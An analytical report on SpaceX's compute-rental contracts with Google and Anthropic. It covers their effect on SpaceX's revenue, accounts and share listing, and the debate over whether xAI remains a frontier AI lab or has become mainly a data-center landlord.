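Google pays rent to SpaceX, a company it partly owns. The rent raises SpaceX's revenue and perhaps its share price, and Alphabet reports any rise in the value of its stake as profit. Google also owns part of Anthropic, which buys computing from both SpaceX and Google.

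The main reply is that Google pays the rent out of its own funds, not SpaceX's, for chips that it needs. It bought its first SpaceX shares eight years before Musk founded xAI. It also owns only about 5% of SpaceX, so about 95% of the benefit from its payments goes to other shareholders.

That seems right for Google's contract. The charge is stronger against Anthropic's purchases, because Anthropic has raised a lot of money from investors that also sell it computing, including Google. These links also create a risk for Alphabet, even if every purchase is genuine. If demand for AI fell sharply, its cloud business and its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic would probably lose value together.

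### Blocking rivals, or buying flexibility

Google may also have wanted to keep the GPUs away from competitors such as Anthropic and OpenAI, since the market was sold out. Anthropic would probably have rented them, given how much more it later rented from SpaceX.

But Google probably didn't make the deal to keep computing power from its rivals. At the rate SpaceX reported in October, 110,000 GPUs is only a little over two weeks of installations. Google's contract didn't stop Anthropic from expanding its own, and Google has agreed to supply Anthropic with far more computing than it rents from SpaceX.

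The exit clause better explains why Google chose this kind of deal. At $3 an hour, a five-year lease on the same number of GPUs would cost about $240 million a month, or $14.5 billion in total. Google's payments to SpaceX reach that total after about 16 months. If Google needs the chips for only a year, it pays SpaceX $11 billion and saves about $3.4 billion, despite the much higher monthly price. The saving would be smaller if Google could make good use of the chips in the later years of the lease.

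SpaceX can leave on the same notice, though, and the clause doesn't explain why Google needed outside chips in the first place.

### The risks of using a rival's machines

The most serious risk is that someone at SpaceX copies Gemini. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are enough to run it, and they fit on ordinary storage drives. Google can encrypt them, and recent Nvidia GPUs can keep data encrypted until it is inside the chip and give the customer evidence of which software is running. These protections make theft much harder, but they are less reliable against someone who owns the building and can handle the hardware. Google could reduce the damage by keeping its most advanced models on its own machines. It hasn't said which models it runs at SpaceX's sites.

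SpaceX could also use power consumption and network traffic to estimate how busy Google's cluster is and when demand peaks, without breaking any encryption. Those estimates would be mildly useful to xAI in selling Grok and very useful to SpaceX in negotiating Google's next contract.

Google also depends on Musk remaining willing to rent to it. If SpaceX gave notice during a shortage, Google might have to limit some customers' usage or take compute away from its researchers.

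The deal also fits poorly with Google's goal, set in 2020, of running on carbon-free energy around the clock by 2030. The computing site relies on gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven, some of which lack permits.

These risks are probably tolerable for a temporary deal. If SpaceX copied a customer's model and anyone found out, it could lose Google's $11 billion a year, Anthropic's much larger payments and most potential new customers. Stealing Gemini would have to be extremely valuable to xAI to justify those losses.

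### Musk's claim that Google wants more

Musk's November 28 post is the only public evidence that Google wants to rent more from SpaceX. Google, SpaceX and Musk did not immediately respond to Reuters's requests for comment (Faisal, 2026, *Google Wants More of SpaceX's AI Compute*). Neither company had announced a larger deal by early December.

The claim is believable because Alphabet had said a month earlier that it would use more third-party computing in the fourth quarter. But Alphabet may have meant only the existing contract, since the full fee started in October. Its July statement about the third quarter also matches the period when SpaceX was bringing Google's GPUs online, so neither statement shows that Google wants a second cluster.

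Google can also express interest without spending anything. A company short of compute would naturally ask its suppliers what else they have, and might do so just to compare prices.

How much computing capacity Google needs to rent will depend on how quickly its own data centers open. Gerut puts expected capital expenditure for 2027 at $300 billion, though Alphabet has said only that spending will increase significantly. Renting extra GPUs in Memphis for a few more months would still fit Google's description of the deal as a bridge. A long lease at the sites SpaceX is planning in Texas and Arizona would be harder to call a bridge, because Google could probably build some of its own capacity before SpaceX finishes them.

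## What the rent has done to SpaceX's accounts and its stock market listing

Rent turned the SpaceX AI segment's operating loss of $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 into an operating profit of $0.4 billion in the third. Most of the rent came from Anthropic, because Google didn't owe its full fee until October. In the third quarter, SpaceX spent more than twice as much on AI equipment and buildings as the segment took in.

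### The accounts before the rent

SpaceX had revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025, most of it from Starlink. Starlink's operating margin was 39%, according to the investor Tunguz, which implies an operating profit of about $4.4 billion. The AI segment brought in $3.2 billion and lost $6.36 billion, more than Starlink's entire profit.

More than half of the segment's revenue had little to do with AI. jmaietta, who charts SpaceX's published figures, splits it into $1.84 billion from advertising sold by X and $1.36 billion from "AI solutions and infrastructure", which includes Grok and paid subscriptions to X. Anthropic's original fee was $1.25 billion a month, nearly as much as that second category brought in all year.

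Paying off xAI's debt early also cost SpaceX $1.16 billion in penalties in March, according to The Primer Desk (2026), an anonymous analysis of the company's filings. The penalties are one reason for SpaceX's net loss of $4.8 billion in the first half of 2026, and they shouldn't recur.

### What the contracts added to the share sale

At their full June rates, the Anthropic and Google contracts were worth $26 billion a year, or 1.4 times SpaceX's entire 2025 revenue. SpaceX was seeking a valuation of about $1.75 trillion, or 94 times that revenue. If you add the $26 billion to 2025 revenue and assume it will last, the multiple drops to about 39.

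That is still a very high price. But before May, investors had to rely mostly on forecasts for Grok and for data centers in orbit, whereas the contracts gave SpaceX a large AI income that customers had already agreed to pay. That income should also be profitable, since Google's cluster probably costs SpaceX only about a fifth of the fee to own and run.

In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), dated June 3, SpaceX offered 555,555,555 shares at an expected $135 each, or $75 billion in total. The banks running the sale used their full option on another 83,333,333 shares, which raised the total buyers paid to $86.25 billion. SpaceX received $85.7 billion after commissions and costs.

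### Whether the timing flattered the offering

SpaceX signed the Google contract two days after it published the expected share price and a week before trading began. News reports that day valued the contract at about $30 billion, and investors had only a few days to work out that Google was firmly committed to much less. SpaceX already had a deal with Anthropic, and a second one, with a company that builds its own data centers, made computer rental look like a business rather than a one-off. Google also stood to gain from a successful listing because it owned about 5% of SpaceX.

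The main evidence against this suspicion is that SpaceX expected $135 a share before the Google contract and sold shares at that price after it. This evidence is fairly weak, because SpaceX and its banks presumably knew on June 3 that a deal with Google was close and could have set the price with that in mind. The deal may also have helped them sell the extra shares.

SpaceX had little choice but to disclose the contract once it signed. Buyers in a US share sale can sue a company that omits facts important to their decision, and Google's $11 billion a year equals 59% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. SpaceX could have delayed signing until after the sale, but then it could hardly have started delivering capacity in June. Its June 5 filing also disclosed the 90 days' notice and Google's rights if delivery was late, both of which count against the contract's headline value.

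SpaceX's disclosure was incomplete. Share buyers didn't learn the reduced fee for the summer, and SpaceX published no figure for the firm part of its cloud contracts until August. It also kept the contracts themselves private, having told the SEC that its business didn't depend on its contract with Anthropic.

That answer was reasonable in June, but it is weaker now that Anthropic is SpaceX's largest customer and neither side can give notice until 2027. SpaceX's argument that it could easily find another customer still holds as long as chips are scarce.

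Overall, the Google contract probably did help the offering, and a careful buyer could still have found its main weakness in the filing.

### The rent reaches the accounts

The table gives SpaceX's results in billions of dollars. Customer B is almost certainly Anthropic.

| | 2025, full year | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company revenue | 18.67 | 4.69 | 7.81 | 14.58 |
| AI segment revenue | 3.20 | 0.82 | 2.56 | 7.56 |
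| Revenue from Customer B | None | None | 1.52 | 5.03 |
| AI segment operating profit or loss | −6.36 | −2.47 | −1.26 | 0.43 |
| Capital expenditure, AI | 12.7 | 7.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| Capital expenditure, whole company | 20.7 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 19.6 |

The Customer B figures come from percentages that SpaceX published. The customer accounted for 19.5% of revenue in the second quarter, 34.5% in the third, and 24.2% over the first nine months. The nine-month share comes to $6.55 billion, the same as the second and third quarters combined, so Customer B paid little or nothing before April. That fits Anthropic, which signed in May, and supports Bloomberg's report that Anthropic is Customer B.

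SpaceX (2026) attributed $1.6 billion of new second-quarter revenue to its cloud contracts. The AI segment's operating loss shrank by $1.2 billion from the first quarter. It shrank that quickly partly because SpaceX was already paying for many of the chips. Over the same period, the segment's cost of revenue rose by $650 million and its research spending fell by $201 million. When SpaceX rents out a chip that had been training Grok, its cost probably moves from research to cost of revenue, leaving total costs almost unchanged.

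SpaceX's AI segment had an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the second quarter. SpaceX prefers to point to adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit by which the segment made $1.1 billion, but which leaves out depreciation and pay in shares, among other things. The operating loss is the better guide because depreciation, which was $1.9 billion, is the main cost for a business that rents out chips.

The segment made a profit of $431 million in the third quarter, its first profitable quarter since it became part of SpaceX. Revenue rose by $5.0 billion and costs by $3.3 billion. Some of the extra cost came from running more machines and some from Cursor, which SpaceX had agreed to buy for $60 billion. The profit was thin enough that the segment would have lost money again if Anthropic had paid 9% less and nothing else had changed.

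The company as a whole made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, Gerut reported, which is also less than Anthropic paid. SpaceX's net profit was $4.4 billion, but at least $1.6 billion of that must have come from something other than running the business, such as investment gains or tax, so operating profit is a better measure of the rent's effect.

### How much of the AI revenue is rent

SpaceX doesn't report rent separately, but its second-quarter figures allow an estimate. The AI segment brought in $367 million from advertising and $2,194 million from "AI solutions and infrastructure". Cloud contracts accounted for $1.6 billion of the second amount, leaving about $600 million for Grok, X subscriptions and anything else. Rent was therefore about 62% of the segment's total revenue.

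Anthropic (Customer B) paid $1.52 billion of the $1.6 billion in rent. The remaining $80 million or so came from all other customers, including whatever Google paid for June.

The third quarter's AI revenue is harder to divide because it also includes Cursor's sales. Customer B alone accounted for $5.03 billion, so rent was at least 67% of AI revenue. If advertising, Grok and X subscriptions stayed at their second-quarter level, they brought in a little under $1 billion, leaving $1.6 billion from Cursor, Google and smaller tenants. One of the smaller tenants is Reflection AI, an American company that develops its own models, according to *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Even if Cursor earned almost nothing, rent can't have been much more than 87% of AI revenue.

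杨 (2026) reports in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3* that only two customers supplied more than 10% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. One was Customer B. The other supplied 16.6% and was probably the US government, since it had also supplied about a fifth of revenue in 2025. If so, Google paid less than 10% of the quarter's revenue, or $1.46 billion, compared with the $2.76 billion it would have paid for three months at the full fee.

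The full monthly fee should raise Google's payments by at least $1.3 billion from the third quarter to the fourth. Most of the increase should be profit, because SpaceX had already installed many of the chips and was bearing their costs.

### Why $75 billion of contracts counts as $14.1 billion

Remaining performance obligations are the standard accounting measure of sales that a company has contracted but not yet delivered. Suppose a customer signs a two-year contract at $100 a month and can't leave early. After five months, the supplier's remaining performance obligations are $1,900. If the customer can leave without penalty on 90 days' notice, accountants count only about $300.

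The measure therefore depends heavily on how long customers are bound. The neocloud CoreWeave reported remaining performance obligations of $132.3 billion at the end of September (Sean, 2026, *Revenue Backlog vs RPO*). That total includes $10.0 billion of deferred revenue, which customers had already paid for later service. SpaceX's whole backlog was $47.5 billion at the end of June, including rocket launches and government satellite contracts.

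SpaceX reported $14.1 billion in "contracted sales" for its new cloud contracts. This is far less than the $75 billion headline value of the Anthropic and Google deals, because SpaceX counts only the period in which neither side can cancel. It is still well above the roughly $9 billion that capefearadvisors derived from the published exit terms.

SpaceX's filings explain most of the difference. In its second-quarter results, the company defines contracted sales to include revenue already earned from the contracts. The $9 billion estimate left out the reduced fees that Anthropic and Google paid while their capacity was coming online. It also used Anthropic's first terms, before the final prospectus ruled out notice for the first three months.

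With those corrections, the total can be rebuilt approximately:

| Part of the contracted sales | Amount |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, reduced fee for May and June (Customer B's second-quarter revenue) | $1.5 billion |
| Anthropic, full June rate for July to October | $5.0 billion |
| Google, full fee for October to March | $5.5 billion |
| Remainder: Google's reduced fee from June to September, and other contracts | $2.1 billion |
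| **Total reported by SpaceX** | **$14.1 billion** |

Google's summer payments were probably under $1.6 billion, so at least $500 million came from elsewhere. That money could have come from another tenant or from an early expansion of Anthropic's contract, since SpaceX and Anthropic amended it several times after May.

This also helps clarify when Google can give notice, which is still an open question. If Google could have left as early as January 1, its firm payments at the full rate would be $2.8 billion. The remainder in the table would then grow to $4.8 billion, and more than $3 billion of it would have to come from other contracts. That isn't impossible, but it makes the other interpretation, that Google can't give notice until January, more likely.

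SpaceX had recognized about $1.6 billion of the $14.1 billion as revenue by the end of June, leaving $12.5 billion, a little over a quarter of its backlog. CoreWeave's obligations were more than ten times as large. From January, Google's contract will add only about three months of fees to SpaceX's remaining performance obligations, even if Google stays until 2029, so the gap doesn't mean that SpaceX's tenants are planning to leave.

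### One customer for a third of revenue

Anthropic now brings SpaceX more revenue than the US government does, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*. Anthropic also rents from the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda, 杨 noted. One customer owed 27.7% of the money SpaceX was waiting to collect at the end of September, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

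SpaceX's revenue is likely to become more concentrated. Once SpaceX delivers Anthropic's full capacity, Anthropic and Google will together pay about $4.0 billion a month. If SpaceX reaches its target of $100 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, or $8.3 billion a month, these two customers will supply almost half of that revenue.

Having Google as a second large tenant makes SpaceX less dependent on Anthropic in some ways. Google can pay its bills whatever happens to the AI market, while Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter. But a glut of chips would probably make both want to leave at the same time, so Google reduces SpaceX's risk less than an ordinary second customer would.

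Investors may not see Google as a separate line in SpaceX's accounts for some time. The next report will cover all of 2026, and Google's payments for that year will probably be under 10% of SpaceX's revenue. Google could first pass 10% in the report for the first quarter of 2027. If Google is not listed there, that would suggest either that SpaceX's revenue had grown enormously or that Google was no longer paying the full fee.

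### Where the money goes

SpaceX put about $40 billion of capital expenditure into AI in the first nine months of 2026. Its AI segment took in $10.9 billion of revenue in the same period, and much of that went on running costs. SpaceX is therefore paying for most of the construction with money from the share sale, borrowing and Starlink's profits.

The spending will also keep pushing costs up. If most of the $40 billion went on servers that last five years or more, it will eventually add as much as $2 billion of depreciation each quarter, more than four times the AI segment's third-quarter profit. Some of that depreciation has already started, but SpaceX will need much more rent, or more customers for Grok and Cursor, to keep the segment profitable.

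SpaceX had $93.5 billion in cash and cash equivalents at the end of June. By the end of September this had fallen to $51.3 billion, according to the company's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Capital expenditure explains less than half of the fall. SpaceX may have moved some of the rest into marketable securities, which would still be available to spend.

SpaceX has also borrowed a lot. In June it sold $25 billion of bonds that mature between 2031 and 2056, at an average interest rate of 5.855%. The interest is about $1.5 billion a year, equal to about seven weeks of Google's fee. In October, the news site Wallstreetcn reported that Musk said SpaceX had completed $40 billion of debt financing for GPUs.

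The Primer Desk objects that SpaceX is paying for its AI expansion with commitments it can't cancel, while its customers can cancel on 90 days' notice. This is the best argument against treating the rent as safe. The mismatch isn't alarming at the current scale, because SpaceX would recover the cost of a cluster like Google's even if it had to re-rent the chips at a much lower price. Starlink also made an operating profit of $2.37 billion in the third quarter, which would cover the interest on the June bonds several times over.

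The objection will become more serious if analysts' forecasts are right. Gerut reported that Melissa Otto, head of research at S&P's Visible Alpha, cited analysts' estimates that SpaceX's capital expenditure will grow from about $70 billion this year to $197.4 billion in 2028, and that its debt will reach $350 billion in 2029. At the rate on the June bonds, interest on that much debt would be about $20 billion a year, nearly twice what Google pays. SpaceX would need to sign and keep several more tenants of Google's size.

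### How investors reacted

The shares rose well above the offer price after the listing, peaking at $211 (Fortune, 2026), and then lost all of the gain. On August 4, before SpaceX published its first results as a listed company, they rose 9.4% to close at $125.33 (Axios, *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO*, 2026). The next day they fell 13.6% to close at $108.27. Reports that measured the fall earlier put it at more than 8% in late trading (Axios) and 11% (The Next Web, *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*).

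SpaceX's revenue was $7.8 billion, about $900 million above analysts' forecasts, and Fortune (2026) reported that its loss was less than half what they had predicted.

SpaceX's quarterly AI capital expenditure was 47.5% higher than analysts expected, according to S&P Global (2026). SpaceX spent $15.8 billion, which implies that analysts had expected about $10.7 billion. The $5.1 billion overrun was nearly as much as Google's entire firm commitment at the full rate.

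Investors also knew that SpaceX's employees and early shareholders would soon be free to sell, because part of the lock-up, the usual temporary ban on insider selling after a listing, was about to end. But S&P Global found that the shares recovered as it ended, so fear of insider selling was probably not the main problem. Part of the fall on August 5 also reversed the previous day's rise. The shares ended about 5% below their August 3 price and 20% below the offer price.

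By October SpaceX's shares were above $135 again. Musk said on October 19 that he would give every child in America one share. Gerut valued the gift at about $10.5 billion for 72 million children, which implies a share price of about $146. The next day SpaceX reported third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion, against a forecast of $12.9 billion. AI revenue was $1.1 billion above forecast. Customers were now paying for some of the equipment that had alarmed investors in August.

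Bloomberg's report on October 29 that Anthropic was Customer B had little effect on SpaceX's share price. The shares fell 0.9% that day and another 1.7% in late trading, according to 杨. Investors had seen the 34.5% figure in SpaceX's quarterly filing a week earlier, and Anthropic had published its new terms on October 26, so only the link between the two was new.

By then Wall Street was losing confidence in neoclouds, Yang wrote. Musk argued that SpaceX was different because it also had income from Starlink and launches. He said that lenders had almost stopped funding companies whose only substantial revenue came from AI data centers, and that most of the 200 or more neoclouds would fail or merge. If he is right, SpaceX's other income would help it borrow more cheaply than its competitors, but it would also mean that lenders don't trust rent on its own.

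Analysts still disagree widely about what SpaceX is worth. In the autumn, Google's share-price page listed price targets from 35 analysts, ranging from $75 to $450 with an average of $216. Different views on Starship and Starlink must explain much of that range, but an analyst who assumes the tenants will stay until 2029 will also get a much higher number than one who counts only the firm commitments.

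### The revenue targets

SpaceX aims to reach annualized revenue of $100 billion by the end of 2026. Its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, was $58 billion. In August its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said the cloud contracts and Cursor had brought the target within reach.

He was probably right. The other cloud contracts that SpaceX had signed by early August add an average of $1.1 billion a month to the $4.0 billion from Anthropic and Google. Starlink, launches, advertising, Grok and X subscriptions brought in roughly $2.7 billion a month in the third quarter. Together these come to $7.8 billion a month, or about $93 billion a year, before counting Cursor or any growth at Starlink, whose revenue rose by more than a fifth between the second and third quarters. The total would be lower if the other cloud contracts overlapped with Anthropic's enlarged deal, or if SpaceX delivered Anthropic's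 capacity late.

About 60% of the $100 billion would then be rent. An annualized figure scales a short period up to a full year, so rent from a tenant who may leave in April counts the same as rent from one who has signed for five years.

Musk's longer-term target is $1 trillion in annual revenue. He said in August that SpaceX's internal projections for reaching it had moved up from 2031 to 2030, with some chance of 2029. Starting from $100 billion at the end of 2026, revenue would have to grow by about 78% a year for four years. The additional $900 billion a year would take more than 80 contracts the size of Google's, so renting out computers on anything like today's scale can't get SpaceX there.

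## Whether xAI is still a frontier lab or has become a data-center landlord

xAI makes most of its money by renting out computers, and Musk says its models aren't as good as the best. But it is still training new ones, and SpaceX paid $60 billion for the coding tool Cursor to help it catch up.

A frontier lab trains models good enough to compete with the best available, while a data-center landlord earns mainly from renting its machines to other companies. One company can be both. Google trains Gemini and rents computers to many customers, including Anthropic, and is still clearly a frontier lab. Rental income alone therefore doesn't determine what xAI is, which also depends on whether Grok can compete with the best models and whether renting out chips makes Grok harder to improve.

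### The case that xAI is a landlord

Three days after the Google deal, the software developer Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, compared xAI to a real estate investment trust, which owns buildings and earns income from rent. He thought the coming share sale, a real shortage of compute and xAI's talent for building data centers probably all played a part.

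The comparison to a landlord looks more accurate now than it did in June. The AI segment's quarterly revenue grew by $6.7 billion between the first and third quarters, and Anthropic's payments account for three-quarters of that growth. Rent made up between 35% and 45% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, a share that some headlines overstate. For example, TechRadar's summary of Udinmwen (2026), *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, attributes more than half of SpaceX's revenue to the two tenants. The whole AI segment brought in 52%, including revenue from Grok, Cursor and advertising on X.

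Musk seems to have noticed the change too. In November he reportedly renamed his AI engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete" for a short time, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). He probably meant the name to sting, and he would have had little reason to provoke the engineers building Grok if he had given up on it.

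Musk's instructions to staff are better evidence. According to a New York Times report summarized by Kitson (2026) in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, Musk pressed them to pay more attention to revenue per GPU than to technical benchmarks. Udinmwen adds that Musk called wasting GPUs a firing offense.

Suppose xAI trains Grok on 10% of the 1.7 gigawatts it had at the end of September, or about 94,000 of its newest GPUs. Owning and running them costs SpaceX around $165 million a month, but renting them out at Google's price would bring in $790 million. Grok, X subscriptions and advertising together earned a little under $1 billion in the whole second quarter. Since May, xAI has had to justify losing a large amount of rent on every chip it keeps for research.

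The investment newsletter Beyond The Hype (2026) takes the argument furthest in *SpaceX Infra Build Out Heading Toward Peaker Plant Niche*. It considers SpaceX already out of the frontier race and compares its data centers to peaker plants, the power stations that run only when demand is highest and charge high prices. The comparison fits Google, which describes its deal as bridge capacity, better than it fits Anthropic, which keeps renting more.

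### The case that xAI is still a lab

SpaceX has never told investors that it will stop developing AI models. In the May prospectus passage that Willison quoted, it claimed to have enough compute for both its own products and the companies that rent it, citing Grok 5, which was then in training at Colossus II.

The 90-day exits are also part of this case because they let SpaceX take chips back if Grok suddenly needs them. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, July 2026) attributes this point to Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management at Carnegie Mellon University.

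The right to reclaim chips is weaker evidence than it was then. Under the October terms, SpaceX can't take anything back from Anthropic before April. Reclaiming chips would also be an odd way to supply Grok. Ending Google's contract would cost SpaceX $11 billion a year in rent and would free only about as many GPUs as it was installing every two weeks in October. If xAI needs more compute, it can keep some of the new machines.

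SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, which programmers use to write and change code with AI models, is the strongest evidence that xAI is still a frontier lab. A company that only wanted to rent out GPUs would have no use for a coding tool. The deal closed on August 15 for $60 billion, about twice the headline value of Google's contract and 1.5 times what SpaceX spent on AI buildings and equipment in the first nine months of the year.

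SpaceX already held an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion and would have owed $10 billion if it declined, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. So by August the choice was whether to spend $50 billion on top of the $10 billion it would have owed anyway, which is still an enormous bet on selling AI software.

Musk explained the purchase to Cursor's employees at a meeting around the day it closed. He told them that Tesla and SpaceX dominated their industries but xAI had "fallen behind", and that he wasn't used to losing. Five anonymous insiders gave this account to The Information, according to Pearl (2026) in *Not 'Used to Losing'*. Their account fits what Musk has said in public.

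Cursor gives xAI many paying programmers to offer Grok to, and data on which suggestions they accept, which is useful for training a coding model. But Cursor became popular partly by offering other companies' models, including Claude, and some customers will leave if SpaceX pushes them toward Grok before it is good enough. DevOps.com reported that SpaceX had renamed the product Grok Build by early December.

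### The view that rent pays for the lab

A third possibility is that the rental income keeps the lab going. The usual comparison is Amazon, which started renting out computers in 2006 while its retail business kept growing. By 2024, the rental business made $39.8 billion of the company's $68.6 billion operating profit. Netflix uses Amazon's cloud even though the two compete in video, much as Google and Anthropic now use xAI's machines.

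Sean Cray, an analyst at the rating agency Moody's, similarly said the AI segment's revenue "doesn't strictly have to come from Grok", so the leases give SpaceX a way to make the segment profitable even if Grok doesn't catch up soon.

SpaceX's accounts show that its AI segment made an operating profit in the third quarter after paying for Grok's research. Without Anthropic's $5.0 billion, the segment would have made a heavy loss. Rent therefore covers the lab's running costs, but not construction, which cost more than twice the segment's revenue.

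The comparison with Amazon has two problems. Amazon's online store needed few computers compared with its cloud business, so cloud customers never took much capacity away from it, whereas Grok needs the same scarce chips that xAI's tenants want. Amazon was also already very good at selling things online when it started its cloud business, while xAI began renting out chips when its main product was behind its competitors.

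On the August earnings call, an analyst asked how much of the capacity arriving in 2027 SpaceX would have to keep for training Grok. Musk said "maybe 10%", according to SpaceX, with far more going to inference or to customers who rent it.

Even a tenth of SpaceX's compute could make the lab much bigger than it is today. If SpaceX reached 13 gigawatts at the end of 2027, Grok's training would get 1.3 gigawatts, nearly as much as the company's entire fleet in June 2026.

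xAI's competitors are growing too. Beyond The Hype estimates from Anthropic's filings that Anthropic uses about two-thirds of its compute for training. Anthropic has arranged for about 10 gigawatts from Amazon, Google and Broadcom. If it uses the same fraction of that capacity for training once it opens, it will be training on more than 6 gigawatts, about five times Grok's share. The two-thirds estimate is one investor's reading of the filings and could be well off, but the gap would be large even if the true fraction were a third.

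### How much of its compute xAI rents out

In June, the Anthropic and Google contracts covered about 435,000 GPUs, which need roughly 0.7 gigawatts. SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of that month, so tenants had contracted for about half of its capacity, although SpaceX was still bringing Google's part online.

The share in December is harder to work out because nobody has published a GPU count for Anthropic's larger contract. One way to estimate it is to assume that Anthropic pays Google's price for everything it has added since June. Its extra $1.85 billion a month would then rent about 221,000 GPUs, bringing its total to 0.9 gigawatts. Google has about 0.2 gigawatts, and the other cloud customers that SpaceX signed by early August would have a little over 0.2 at the same price.

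That adds up to 1.3 gigawatts, or between 44% and 53% of what SpaceX expects to have at the end of the year. If Anthropic got its additional chips at the cheaper June price, the share is 60% to 72%. The share is lower if some of the unnamed customers' $6.7 billion is part of Anthropic's expansion.

Either way, xAI probably still has at least 0.7 gigawatts for itself, which is more than it had in total in September 2025. Some of that capacity serves Grok's users, some presumably runs Cursor, and some consists of chips that SpaceX has installed but not yet switched on.

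### How well xAI used its chips before it had tenants

xAI doesn't seem to have used Colossus 1 well. Bloomberg reported in June that SpaceX had trouble with delays on the connections between Colossus 1 and its other data centers, and with mismatched chips. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, attributed the lease to those problems.

Both problems slow training, because the faster chips have to wait. Huxiu reports that the mixture of chip designs at Colossus 1 made training Grok so difficult that xAI moved the work to Colossus II and left a lot of capacity idle. Musk has confirmed that xAI moved the work, but he hasn't confirmed that the chip mixture was the reason.

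None of these accounts gives the share of chips that stood idle, and "idle" is ambiguous here. A GPU can be in use all day and still get little done if it spends most of its time waiting for data. A lab gives up less computing by renting out chips like that than by renting out chips that work well together.

Leasing out Colossus 1 didn't really conflict with xAI's work as a frontier lab. An engineering mistake had left xAI unable to use the machines properly for training, and Anthropic, which wanted them for inference, leased them for $1.25 billion a month.

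The later contracts support the landlord view much better than the lease on Colossus 1 does. Google's GPUs are probably in Colossus II, where xAI trains its own models, and are probably among the newest it has. SpaceX rented out chips there that it could have used for Grok, and it did so again when it enlarged Anthropic's contract. In both cases it chose based on what would earn more.

### Grok's record in 2026

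SpaceX has kept releasing models, but Musk's own comparisons put them behind. The table gives what he or the company said about each version.

| Model | Timing | What SpaceX or Musk said |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Released in July | "A huge improvement"; use by customers tripled after the release |
| Grok 4.6 | Planned for mid-August | Nothing specific |
| Grok 4.7 | Planned for around the start of September | Nothing specific |
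| Grok 4.8 | Unreleased on November 10 | "Not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Grok 5 | In training in May; planned for the end of 2026 | Will pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months of November 10 |

Musk's statement about Grok 4.8 is the most credible, because he rated a competitor's product above one he was about to sell. His forecast for Grok 5 is less reliable. Even if Grok 5 passes Opus 5.5 by February, the other labs will have had three months to release something better.

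xAI's release schedule is also slipping a little. In August, Musk expected development to speed up, with Grok 4.6 and 4.7 arriving two or three weeks apart. If Grok 4.7 came out on time, at least ten weeks then passed without a Grok 4.8 release.

The tripling in Grok's use is encouraging but hard to interpret. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said on the August call that it happened "out of the gate", which usually means a rush of people trying something new. She gave no starting figure, so use could have tripled from very little. Google publishes the number of tokens its models handle per minute, so anyone can follow its growth. In July Quiroz-Gutierrez said Grok lagged Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in revenue and capability.

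Musk's other plan for Grok 5 is to train it on all the data SpaceX has produced in about 25 years. He thinks this will make it "by far the best engineer". No competitor can buy that data, and records of real designs and failures could well help with rocket engineering. It's less clear that they would help Grok with the office work and programming that most business customers pay for.

xAI has also learned from its competitors' models in a way that makes it look like a follower. Huxiu reported that the company ran a months-long project to train its own coding model on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. A model trained this way can get close to the original cheaply, but it tends to inherit the original's limits.

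After Anthropic cut off xAI's access to Claude, xAI engineers reportedly kept using it without permission through personal accounts and an intermediary called Blackbox AI. The last reported use was in mid-May, about two weeks after SpaceX signed Anthropic as a tenant. Musk had already admitted that xAI partly used OpenAI's models to train Grok, and said the practice was common in the industry.

### The people who build Grok

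Staff turnover is the strongest evidence against the view that xAI is still a frontier lab. At least eight of Musk's eleven co-founders had left by mid-May. The team responsible for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, had shrunk from more than 20 people to fewer than five in a year. Grok Code, the programming product, had gone through at least four heads in a few months, and the latest left in May. All these figures come from Huxiu, which also reported that someone had accidentally deleted important training data and that talks about working with the French lab Mistral had broken down.

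That same month, SpaceX told investors that it was training Grok 5. Both can be true, since a few engineers can keep a training run going once others have designed it. But five people is very few for a model that is supposed to overtake Anthropic's, and designing the next one with so few people would be even harder.

The figures predate the purchase of Cursor, which brought in a whole company of engineers who built AI tools for programmers. They know what programmers want and have adapted models to it. They probably cannot replace pretraining specialists, because pretraining is a different skill and few people have done it at this scale.

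SpaceX kept cutting other parts of the lab in the autumn. In one week in November, it laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Kitson, however, says that team ended in September, along with an AI tutoring program. SpaceX also moved people from a project called Digital Optimus to Grok's core functions.

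These cuts could mean that SpaceX is either refocusing the lab or running it down. Making video uses a lot of compute, and a lab that is behind in programming might sensibly drop video to concentrate on its main model. Moving the Digital Optimus staff to Grok fits that explanation. However, the cuts also free GPUs that SpaceX can rent out, as a data-center landlord would. Changes to the pretraining team would show which explanation is right, but no figure for that team later than May is public.

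### Other tenants

SpaceX has more customers than Anthropic and Google, but it has named few of them.

| Company | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed, and enlarged by October | Filings by both companies |
| Google | Signed in June | SpaceX's filing |
| Reflection AI | Reported as a tenant | Reuters |
| Customers behind $6.7 billion of contracts | Signed by early August; names not public | SpaceX's earnings call |
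| The Pentagon | In talks in July | The Wall Street Journal, citing sources |
| Microsoft | In talks over the summer | The Information, citing sources |
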